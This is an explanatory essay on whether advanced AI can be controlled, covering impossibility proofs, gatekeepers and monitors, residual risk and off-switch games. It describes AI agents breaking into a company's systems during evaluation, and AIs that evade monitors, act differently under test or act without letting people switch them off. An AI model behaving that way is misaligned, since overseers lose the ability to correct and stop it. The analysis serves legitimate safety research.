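# Deciding what to do about advanced AI when nobody knows whether it can be controlled

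## What controlling an AI means, and the two things nobody has proved

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the work that used to require human thought. The leading ones act as agents. A person sets a goal, and the system plans, writes and runs code, and uses the internet for hours with little supervision. Their successors may include a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has proved that people could keep such a system under control, or that they couldn't. Laboratories, regulators, governments and voters have to decide what to do in the meantime.

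Controlling an AI means being able to make it do what people want, and to correct or stop it when it doesn't. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, points out that people often confuse the two. Alignment is one way to achieve control. Another is to limit what an AI can do, whatever its goals, for instance by running it in a closed environment or fitting an off switch. An AI can also be aligned without being controlled. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the example of a baby, whose far more capable parents look after its interests although it doesn't control them.

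Loss of control happens when an AI acts against human wishes in a way that people can no longer reverse. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People stopped the agents, so by this definition nobody lost control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control more loosely, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel, 40 experts working under a United Nations mandate, found that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people could stop more capable ones.

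*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control even more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control, even though no AI has gained any. That is a real problem, but whether to build a superintelligence depends mainly on whether people could still direct and stop it.

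### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control over an AI by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway, taking the words almost literally |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Drives to the first rest stop, on the guess that the passenger wants a toilet |
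| Delegated | Waits for no command, and stops at a gym because a workout would do the passenger good |

Further down the table, the car relies more on its own judgement and less on the passenger's words. Under explicit control, the passenger keeps all the authority but ends up stopped in fast traffic. Under delegated control, the passenger may end up healthier, but Yampolskiy says the AI is in control. Delegated control counts as human control only if the passenger can still refuse the gym and the car then drives on.

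Aligned control sounds like the best of the four, but the system can misjudge what a person wants. If the passenger smelled smoke, the car has guessed wrong, and the outcome depends on whether a second, sharper command overrides its guess. The definition of control therefore needs its second half, the ability to correct or stop the system.

Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both control and safety, because an AI that obeys people will carry out their foolish and malicious orders, and one that overrules them has taken over. His argument is convincing at the two ends of the table but weaker in the middle, where an AI could interpret an order sensibly and still give way when the person insists. The hard part is whether a superintelligence would give way, which the car example can't show.

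### What "controllable" leaves out

Nobody can check the claim "AI is controllable" until someone specifies which system it refers to, who controls that system, by when, and with how much residual risk. Residual risk is the chance of losing control that remains after the best available safeguards are in place.

Take the system first. A program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable, because people can verify its source code. Yampolskiy's argument concerns the opposite extreme, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He picked it deliberately: a method that handled the worst case would handle the easier ones. But the inference doesn't run backwards. If no method can control a self-improving superintelligence, some method may still control next year's model, and Yampolskiy leaves such cases to later work. (He does expect technology to force the hardest case on people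 eventually.)

Chin and colleagues observe that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. For example, a company may have an off switch that no regulator can reach. Yampolskiy quotes Dustin Juliano's "global" version of the problem, which requires that no advanced AI anywhere escape human control. A laboratory could control every model it owns and the global version would still fail if someone else's model escaped.

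A deadline matters because a control method is of little use if it arrives after the system. How long control has to last also matters. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into their premises, describes Yampolskiy's standard as a permanent guarantee that the most complex software ever written will have no bugs for a hundred years or more.

Much of the public disagreement is about residual risk. Yampolskiy holds that there is no such thing as partial safety where human survival is at stake. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, but that the right choices can make them very small. Neither of them believes in a perfect guarantee. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed impossibility results, which are proofs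 that nobody can do a given task under stated assumptions, and concluded that some of these rule out 100% guarantees of security. But a risk that isn't zero could be one in a million or one in two, and hardly anyone would treat those alike.

The standard also needs to specify a time period. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control, if it stays constant, becomes about a 9.5% chance over a century.

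A given kind of AI is controllable, in the sense used here, if people could find and use a method in time to keep it under control to a stated standard. With invented figures, a complete claim might be that the operators of a model due for release in March can keep it under control with methods that will be ready by then, and that the chance of losing control during its two years of service is below 1 in 10,000.

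### Does a method exist, will people find it, and will builders use it?

That definition contains three separate questions, and people often answer one of them as if they had answered another.

Whether a method of control exists in principle depends on every design anyone could ever think of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the problem whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, points out that a single working design would refute a claim of impossibility. He also notes that people use "impossible" to mean either that there is a proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky had often called the task impossible, always in the second sense.

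Yudkowsky is much gloomier about whether people will find a method in time than about whether one exists. With 200 years to work and no penalty for failure, he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances. But he thought it more likely that the problem has a solution nobody will get around to finding in time than that it is impossible to solve.

The remaining question is whether AI developers will use a method of control once they have one. Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends heavily on its developers: how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Competition makes caution harder. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI, notes that each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others.

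However, the builders' care helps only if they have methods that work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection is fair on this point, because builders could carefully use every method they have and still lack an adequate one.

The questions are worth keeping separate because a "no" to each calls for a different response. If no method exists, more research time won't produce one, and the only protection is not to build the system. If a method exists but would take ten years to find, it is worth delaying the system to gain that time. If builders have a method but skip it because it is slow or expensive, a law or an agreement is more likely to help than more research.

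### Two claims without a proof

One unproved claim is that some method would keep a superintelligence under control to an acceptable standard. Yampolskiy looked for a proof and found none, nor even a rigorous argument that the problem is solvable in principle.

The other unproved claim is that control is impossible. Yampolskiy asserts this too and offers a range of arguments for it, but admits in the same paper that "we currently do not know the status of the AI control problem" with any confidence. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy list the uncontrollability of AI as proved only without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions", meaning special, extreme cases. The result is therefore well short of a theorem about the systems anyone is likely to build.

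It is tempting for each side to count the other's missing proof as a point in its own favour. A missing proof is informative only to the extent that somebody would probably have found one by now if the claim were true. Let *p* be the probability that a regulator gives to "control is achievable" before looking for proofs, and let *q* be the chance that, if it is achievable, somebody would already have proved so. After finding no proof, the regulator should believe it with probability

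*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)].

If *p* is 50% and *q* is 2%, the answer is 49.5%, so the regulator has learned almost nothing from the search. If *q* were 80%, the answer would fall to about 17%. The same arithmetic applies to the missing proof of impossibility, with the two possibilities swapped.

*q* is probably small on both sides. Nobody has a superintelligence to examine or a formal definition of "what people want" that could be used in a theorem. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy also quotes, argues that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of its difficulty unless they produce proofs of impossibility. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

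Yampolskiy replies that the burden of proof lies with those who say the problem is solvable. That may well be right, but it is a rule about what to do while nobody knows, and it adds no evidence on whether control is possible. Anyone defending the rule has to show that wrongly assuming control is possible is worse than wrongly assuming it is impossible.

### Two mistakes, and the order of the steps

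A decision-maker can go wrong by building when control fails, or by holding back when control would have worked.

| | Control would work | Control would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | People gain the benefits of advanced AI | Mistake: people lose control |
| **Hold back** | Mistake: people forgo the benefits | People avoid the loss of control |

The argument for fearing the top-right cell most is that its outcome can't be undone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible, because people could never regain control of it or change its goals. People often end up in this cell through a false pass, which is a judgement that an AI is controllable when it is not.

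The other mistake, holding back when AI could have been controlled, also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls a father who died of a disease a few years before its cure, and warns that holding back may leave AI to authoritarian governments. This mistake is also harder to see, because those who hold back may never learn whether they could have controlled AI.

Yampolskiy and Amodei have drawn opposite conclusions from the same lack of proof. In his publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Yampolskiy concludes that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. Amodei concludes that companies should build it carefully and slowly enough to keep it safe, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

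Choosing between them, or finding something better, takes several steps, and most of them need the results of the ones before.

1. Check the arguments that control is impossible and the arguments that it is achievable, noting which system and which standard each one is about.
2. Estimate the chance that control will work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the probability of loss of control "particularly contested", so a range may be more honest than a single figure.
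3. Compare the outcomes of building now, doing more research first, and never building.
4. Choose a decision rule, which is a procedure for picking an action from a table of outcomes, with or without probabilities.
5. Decide whether to wait, and for how long. Waiting for certainty has its own danger: according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.
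6. Allow for rivals who may build anyway.
7. Write down the conditions for going ahead and the findings that would oblige a halt, before anyone has a finished system that they badly want to release.

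## Checking the arguments that control is impossible

Most of the proofs that people can't control a superintelligence build on the halting problem, which is to tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running. In 1936, the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. The arguments about AI reuse the main trick in his proof.

### The halting problem

A program halts if it finishes. A program that prints the number 5 halts, but one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 never does. Suppose someone wrote a tool, Checker, that takes any program and any input and, after a finite time, always correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever".

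We can now write a program called Contrary, which takes a program's code as input and runs Checker to find out whether that program would halt if given its own code. Contrary then does the opposite, looping forever if Checker outputs "halts" and stopping if Checker outputs "runs forever".

The last step is to give Contrary its own code as input. If Checker outputs "halts", Contrary loops forever. If Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary halts. Checker is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a Checker that is right about every program.

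People can write a program that correctly determines whether many other programs will eventually halt. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) states that any attempt at a complete halting checker fails on infinitely many cases, but that an algorithm can still answer correctly for some.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but waiting can't confirm that a program will run forever, because it might stop at the next step.

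### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to almost everything else that programs do. He proved that if the answer to a question about a program's behaviour is yes for some programs and no for others, no tool can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem covers only a program's behaviour, not features of its text, such as whether it is more than 100 lines long, which a tool can easily check.

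Suppose a tool could recognise every program that squares its input. We could then find out whether any program A halts by writing a new program that runs A, ignores the result, and then squares its own input. The new program squares its input if A halts, but never reaches the squaring step if A runs forever. Running the tool on the new program would therefore show whether A halts, and no tool can do that for every A.

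Computer scientists call this a reduction, a proof that anyone who could solve the new problem could also solve one already known to be unsolvable. The same steps work for behaviors other than squaring, such as "deletes a file" or "sends an email".

### From "will it halt" to "will it do harm"

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues replace squaring with harm. They imagine a harm-checker that takes a program and its input, which for a superintelligence would be the state of the world, and decides whether running the program would harm people. A guard then lets the program run only if the checker finds it harmless. Their proof goes as follows.

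1. Assume that someone has a harm-checker that is right about every program.
2. Take any program T. It runs sealed off from the world, so running T hurts nobody.
3. Write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
4. The new program harms people if T halts, and otherwise never gets the chance.
5. Give the new program's code to the harm-checker. The verdict reveals whether T halts.
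6. No tool can reveal that for every T, so no harm-checker is right about every program.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a concrete case. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but Pérez-Acle describes the conjecture as an open problem. His program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and if it finds an exception, it opens a safe that it must never open. The search serves as T. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, but it is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a perfect harm-checker would have to settle the conjecture.

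Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program and could take at least one harmful action. Predicting what it will do is then at least as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do, and they conclude that nobody can compute a strategy to contain it.

The theorem is sound, but its first assumption is also true of a laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee that they are safe. Their definition of containment is also demanding, because the guard must stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. A guard that blocked everything it couldn't clear would keep people safe but fail to meet this definition, so the theorem doesn't rule out a perfectly safe guard that blocks some harmless programs.

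"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" considers restricting AI to programs that people can check, and rejects the idea. It argues that engineers can formally verify software for tasks such as train scheduling, but that people want a superintelligence to tackle epidemics, poverty and climate change, and such a system would take the whole state of the world as its input. That may be right, but it is a judgement about which programs would be useful, and the paper's theorem doesn't show whether it is correct.

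### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle asks what a more modest gatekeeper could still do. An AI assistant writes programs, and the gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. It can use any finite set of rules, but must back every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He examines three requirements.

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
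|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

If a record shows a program opening the safe, it proves a violation that nothing the program does later can undo, but a thousand recorded steps with the safe closed prove very little about the next step. Leaks are even harder to judge from a record. Suppose a program publishes one report for each of two possible secrets, and one report is shorter so far. An observer can't tell whether that report has ended or is just slow. It is also hard to judge from a record whether a program answers every request, because a request that has waited a year may be answered tomorrow, and an answer today is no evidence about the next request.

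More generally, he proved that evidence can confirm a kind of behaviour only when a finite record is enough to establish it. This result is useful for writing AI rules, because a finite record can show that an AI obeyed "Publish a signed statement before acting" but not that it obeyed "Never do X".

Adding more rules won't let a rulebook certify every safe program. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, we can write a program that searches for a proof that the rulebook certifies it, opens the safe if it finds one, and otherwise does nothing. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the proof and open the safe, and the rulebook would be wrong. So the rulebook never certifies the program, even though the program does nothing and is therefore safe. The program only needs to be slightly longer than the rulebook.

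#### What a time limit changes

Real programs run on finite machines, usually with a time limit, and a limit makes all three questions answerable. If programs may run for an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and watch what it does. But Pérez-Acle proved that no method that is always right can be much faster. A program could run the gatekeeper's test on itself and, if the verdict came early, use the remaining time to do the opposite of what it predicted.

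Memory limits help in the same way, and are just as hard to exploit. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states, so a check always finishes if given enough time. But even a machine with 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

#### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

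A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. A checkable list is enough if it contains every program the gatekeeper must allow and none that it must refuse. No such list exists if the gatekeeper must allow every safe program, but one can exist if it only has to allow programs of some simple, recognisable form.

People already use gatekeepers of this kind. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. Proof-carrying code requires each program to come with a machine-checkable proof that it is safe. A runtime monitor intercepts a forbidden operation when the program attempts it, so it doesn't need to predict what the program will do.

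Monitoring is directly relevant to control because control includes being able to stop a system. It works if someone can list the forbidden operations and the AI can't get around the monitor. Opening a safe is easy to list, but "harming people" isn't. Pérez-Acle says that his forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm.

#### How often the problem arises

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to find out how often ordinary programs are unsafe, with 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. He then tried a crude test that runs each program for a fixed number of steps and passes it if it hasn't broken the rule. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. At 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and at 128 steps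 it missed none.

Running the test longer did not eliminate every error. For the secrecy rule, the test still rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length, no matter how long it ran. The rejected programs published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so at any moment one report was ahead of the other.

He also tested eight gatekeepers on programs he had designed to defeat them. Only the one that ran the program for the whole time limit got it right, and the other seven were wrong at every time limit he tried. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

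The finding is about random programs, which Pérez-Acle doesn't offer as a model of what real AI agents write. It is most reassuring about AIs that are trying to help, but people had least to fear from those, since they have no reason to build a trap for the gatekeeper. An AI that is trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper has a strong reason to build one, and may be good at it.

### Yampolskiy's paradox and the intelligence gap

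Yampolskiy also has arguments that don't depend on the halting problem. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) considers an AI under explicit control, which means it takes orders almost literally, and asks what happens if somebody orders it to "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order, so perfect explicit control is impossible. He took the idea from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and from Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematics contains statements that nobody can prove or disprove from its rules.

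This argument is logically valid, but it shows little about danger. A soldier can't obey the order "Disobey!" either, yet armies still command soldiers. In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to a person's control over themselves. The proof also doesn't apply to the off switch, so an operator whose paradoxical order produces nonsense can still shut the system down.

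Yampolskiy makes a different argument about delegated control, where the AI decides what is good for people. An AI that carried out the wishes of a wiser, far more developed humanity would be serving those imagined people, and present-day people might find the results unacceptable. He has no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, the two kinds in between. He calls them trade-offs between control and safety, and concedes that some point along the trade-off could produce a system that is "very beneficial" and carries only limited risk. The survey also lists the controllability of AI under implicit, aligned and delegated control as needing more research.

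The survey rates the proofs one by one, and the ratings vary a good deal.

| Claim | Rating by Brcic and Yampolskiy | Their reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can contain a superintelligence by recognising harm in advance | Proved | None listed |
| Nobody can predict exactly what a superhuman AI will do | Proved, but not rigorously | "Superhuman" lacks a clear definition |
| Nobody can remain safely in control of a superior intelligence | Proved, but not rigorously | "Under degenerate conditions" |
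| Nobody can always switch off an intelligent agent | Not proved | Holds only under limited assumptions; still open |
| Nobody can fully and accurately explain an AI's decisions | Not proved | Treats an explanation as a mathematical proof |

"Degenerate conditions" here means self-contradictory orders such as "Disobey!" Yampolskiy co-wrote the survey, so its modest rating of his own theorem isn't a hostile verdict. The highest-rated claim, from Alfonseca and colleagues, is about recognising harm in advance, which is only one way to keep control.

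Yampolskiy's most intuitive argument is that people can't indefinitely control an AI more intelligent than they are. He supports it with a theorem from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved in 1970 that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people can't model a superintelligence and therefore can't control one.

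However, the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that a regulator can be good enough without being the best. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees with no model of the weather or the building. But a room doesn't resist being controlled, and an advanced AI might. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who think control may be nearly impossible if the gap in intelligence is large and the AI is trying to escape, but who add that its designers decide its goals. Separating intelligence from goals in this way seems right, because a gap in intelligence is most dangerous when the AI wants something that people don't. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case that alignment will fail.

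He also quotes a proof about the global version of the problem, which requires that no advanced AI anywhere escape control. Suppose someone builds an AI and proves it safe. Someone else could extract its code, remove the safety features and spread the altered copy too widely to recall. The proof assumes that nobody can prevent this, but whether anyone can depends on security and law. The proof does show that a safe design isn't enough by itself.

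### Four checks for any impossibility result

New proofs of this kind appear regularly, and regulators and voters won't be able to follow all of the mathematics. They can usually tell how widely a result applies by asking four questions.

1. Does it cover all programs together, or this one? Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to the busy beaver problem, which is to find the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts. No general method exists. When they wrote, about 40 programs of one small size (five states) had resisted every attempt to find out whether they would halt. In 2024 an online collaboration settled that whole size with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remained unsolvable, and these cases turned out to be solvable anyway.

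2. Does it rule out perfection, or also a result that is good enough? Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that perfect guarantees are out of reach but that probabilistic ones are attainable. For example, if an AI completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of them. That holds only if its later tasks are like the tested ones and it doesn't behave differently under test.

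3. Is it about the worst case or the typical one? Quicksort, a standard way to sort a list, is slow in the worst case, and programmers use it because it is nearly always fast. Pérez-Acle's random programs show the same pattern. An intelligent opponent can make the worst case common, though.

4. Is it about judging a finished program, or about choosing which program to build? Nobody can judge every bridge that anyone might conceivably draw, but engineers build the kinds they know how to analyse. AI developers could likewise look for designs that they can check, such as one that always halts. At present this helps less than it does with ordinary software, because developers don't write a neural network's behaviour line by line. They choose the data and the training method and find out afterwards what they have made.

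### Two bolder claims

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the lasting safety of a truly general AI. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search might take impossibly long. His impossibility results concern all finite machines at once and everything that a self-modifying system might become. For self-modifying systems, he uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it will still be safe after its next change.

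Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. That doesn't follow, as a toy example shows. Imagine a program that answers every question with the same number, and raises the number by one each time it modifies itself. The safety rule is that it must always answer and must never answer 7. A program that starts at 6 is safe now and unsafe after one change, so his theorem covers this kind of self-modification. But a program that starts at 8 never stops changing, and it is easy to prove that it will never answer 7. He has confused "no method works for every system" with "no changing system has a proof", and the first of the four checks is for this mistake. A real AI would be far harder to prove things about than this toy, but that is a practical difficulty. He also says that his result doesn't imply that self-modifying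 systems are unsafe.

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, makes the broader claim that any neural network complex enough to be useful is full of points of catastrophic failure. The most common networks compute functions made of straight pieces that meet at kinks, and Yao counts the kinks as catastrophes. On that basis, the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, measured in neurons or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so even a single neuron would be more than 30,000 times too complex. This definition of catastrophe is too broad, because the output changes direction at a kink but doesn't jump, and the change in direction doesn't itself harm anyone.

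An earlier paper, Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025), is more careful in places. It proves that checking an AI for safety is intractable in the worst case. The proof requires an error tolerance below 1 in 2<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* measures how flexible the system is. For *m* = 20 that is roughly one in a million, and the proof doesn't cover looser standards. Yao also claims that safe policies make up exactly 0% of all possible policies, so training would never find one. Yet when Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random, 0.372% of them, about 186, met the paper's own safety threshold. That share is small, but developers don't pick policies at random.

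### When "good enough" may not be enough

These four checks don't show that the impossibility arguments have failed. Two of them depend on the claim that people can live with imperfection, which may not be true when human survival is at stake.

Yao argues this well. A capable AI whose goals conflict with people's doesn't meet situations at random. It searches for the gaps in its restrictions, and so turns rare worst cases into likely ones. It may behave well under test and differently afterwards. The more capable it is, the better it will be at finding gaps, and the more damage it can do once it is through. And people can't learn from a mistake that they don't survive. Small error rates also add up: a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and errs once in a billion will err every 11.6 days. (Yao treats each such error as a catastrophe, which is too pessimistic, since most errors can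 be harmless.)

Brcic and Yampolskiy face the same difficulty. They say that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but ask "how much is enough?" They compare the problem to Pascal's wager, in which the stakes are so large that even a small probability dominates the decision.

Part of the answer depends on time. If the chance of losing control is *r* each year, the chance of losing it at some point within *t* years is

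1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

A constant yearly risk of 1% gives a cumulative risk of about 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. Few people who would accept the yearly risk would accept the cumulative one. But the cumulative risk can be much lower if the yearly risk falls over time. The three illustrative cases below all start with a yearly risk of 1%.

| Yearly risk of losing control | Total after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
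|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| Falls slowly: 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 2.9% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Halves every year | Just under 2% | Just under 2% | Just under 2% |

When the risk halves each year, the yearly figures add up to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ..., which never reaches 2%. So the claim that residual risk always adds up to disaster is false. It is true if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level. When the risk falls slowly, as in the middle row, the total also approaches certainty, but so slowly that it is still only about 5% after a century.

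Compounding also assumes that each year brings a new, independent chance of losing control. Suppose instead that an AI has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that will eventually cause people to lose control, and is otherwise safe. Then the total risk from that AI never exceeds 1%, however long it runs. The real risk is probably a mixture: some is fixed when developers finish a system, and some is added with each successor.

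The impossibility proofs therefore show, at most, that the risk isn't zero. A decision-maker also needs to know how large the risk is and whether it is rising or falling, and the proofs don't establish either. Research, experience and repairing faults before they become disasters could reduce the risk, but it could also grow because each year's systems are more capable than the last.

### Ellen and Landry's argument from selection

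Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety training programmes, and the philosopher Forrest Landry argue that the risk can't keep falling. Their argument is about physical machinery and evolution, and they don't give a mathematical proof like Turing's.

Ellen and Landry start with AI that has become self-sufficient, meaning that it maintains, replaces and extends its own hardware without people. Its parts and code will vary a little over time, and variants whose effects help them last or spread will become more common, whether or not any AI intends this. Machines also work well in conditions that don't suit people. Chip factories use extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and computers don't need breathable air, fresh water or farmland. Ellen and Landry therefore argue that selection will slowly shift the environment towards conditions that suit machines, and eventually people won't be able to live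 in it. They argue that a control system can't prevent this, because it can detect, predict and correct only some of the effects of so much machinery. Their argument applies even to an AI that begins with good goals, since its efforts to control itself have the same limits.

One reply is that evolution needs copying errors, and computers can copy code almost perfectly and check the copies. Ellen and Landry answer that this protects the code but not its effects, because the same code can do different things in new surroundings, and hardware wears and varies too. Another reply is that a control system only has to notice effects that threaten people, and that temperature and air composition are easy to measure. Cells in the human body also mutate and compete, and selection favours those that multiply without restraint, yet the body usually suppresses cancer for decades. It doesn't do so forever,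 which supports Ellen and Landry's argument.

The argument that selection would overwhelm control doesn't include a rate, so a reader can't tell whether this would take 50 years or 50 million. An aligned superintelligence might use that time to get better at suppressing selection. The argument is still a good reason to doubt that the yearly risk would halve, or even fall, on its own once machines can maintain themselves. But it applies only once AI no longer needs people to keep its hardware running, and people could choose not to make AI that independent.

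## Checking the arguments that control can be achieved

Several researchers have proved that an AI of a particular design would stay under control if certain assumptions hold. None of these proofs shows that a superintelligence can be controlled, because nobody yet knows how to make the assumptions true. Experiments on real models are less hypothetical, but they can only test systems that exist now.

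### AI built to halt

The halting problem rules out a method that can judge every possible program, but developers don't have to build every possible program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest building only AIs that are certain to stop. (*Scientific Reports* published the work in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.)

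The design adds a judge and a filter to an AI model. The judge is a program that reads the model's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. The filter lets acceptable outputs through and replaces all others with a stock reply that the judge is known to accept. If someone asks for a poison recipe and the model writes one, the user receives only "I can't help with that." The judge has approved every output that leaves the system, so the system is provably aligned by the judge's standard, whatever the model inside is like.

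The proof requires the model to finish, because otherwise the judge has no output to evaluate. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, since it consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps. But an agent runs the network in a loop, feeding each output back in until the network signals that the task is complete, which may never happen. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They want only about 32 final states, so that human specialists can examine each one.

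The weak point is the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty. It is easy in one of their examples, where an image classifier must output a probability and a filter can force every answer to lie between 0 and 1. It is much harder for an agent that sends emails, because the agent could send ten that each look harmless but together persuade a bank clerk to give away a password. If the output is itself a program, the judge runs into the halting problem again. Halting an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, which may include starting other programs that don't stop.

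A time limit and a check on each output are worth having, especially for narrow tasks where people can say exactly what an acceptable answer is. But a check on a superintelligence's output would have to evaluate work that no person understands, and anyone who could write such a check would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

### The off-switch game

A countermeasure stops an AI by force, but *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when an AI would have a reason to let people stop it.

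In the game, a robot has a plan. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to allow the plan or switch the robot off. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure that the plan is good.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good plan is worth 10 to the person, a bad plan is worth −10, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being good, acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person can tell good plans from bad, they will allow the good ones and stop the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, because the person will use it only when the plan is bad.

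This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can become a disadvantage if the person makes mistakes. In the last column below, the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, stopping a good plan or allowing a bad one.

| Robot's confidence that its plan is good | Act without asking | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
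| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With the fallible person, the robot should wait for a decision when it is 60% or 80% sure that its plan is good, but act without asking when it is 95% or 100% sure. If a good plan would do as much good as a bad one would do harm, waiting is better only when the person's chance of being wrong is lower than the robot's estimate of the chance that its plan is bad.

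Later work allows for people who make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models a robot that can't always trust the person to choose rationally. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its off switch when the person is fully rational, but that when the person is fallible, it leaves the switch alone only if the robot is uncertain. The paper advises against building AI on machine learning models that ignore uncertainty.

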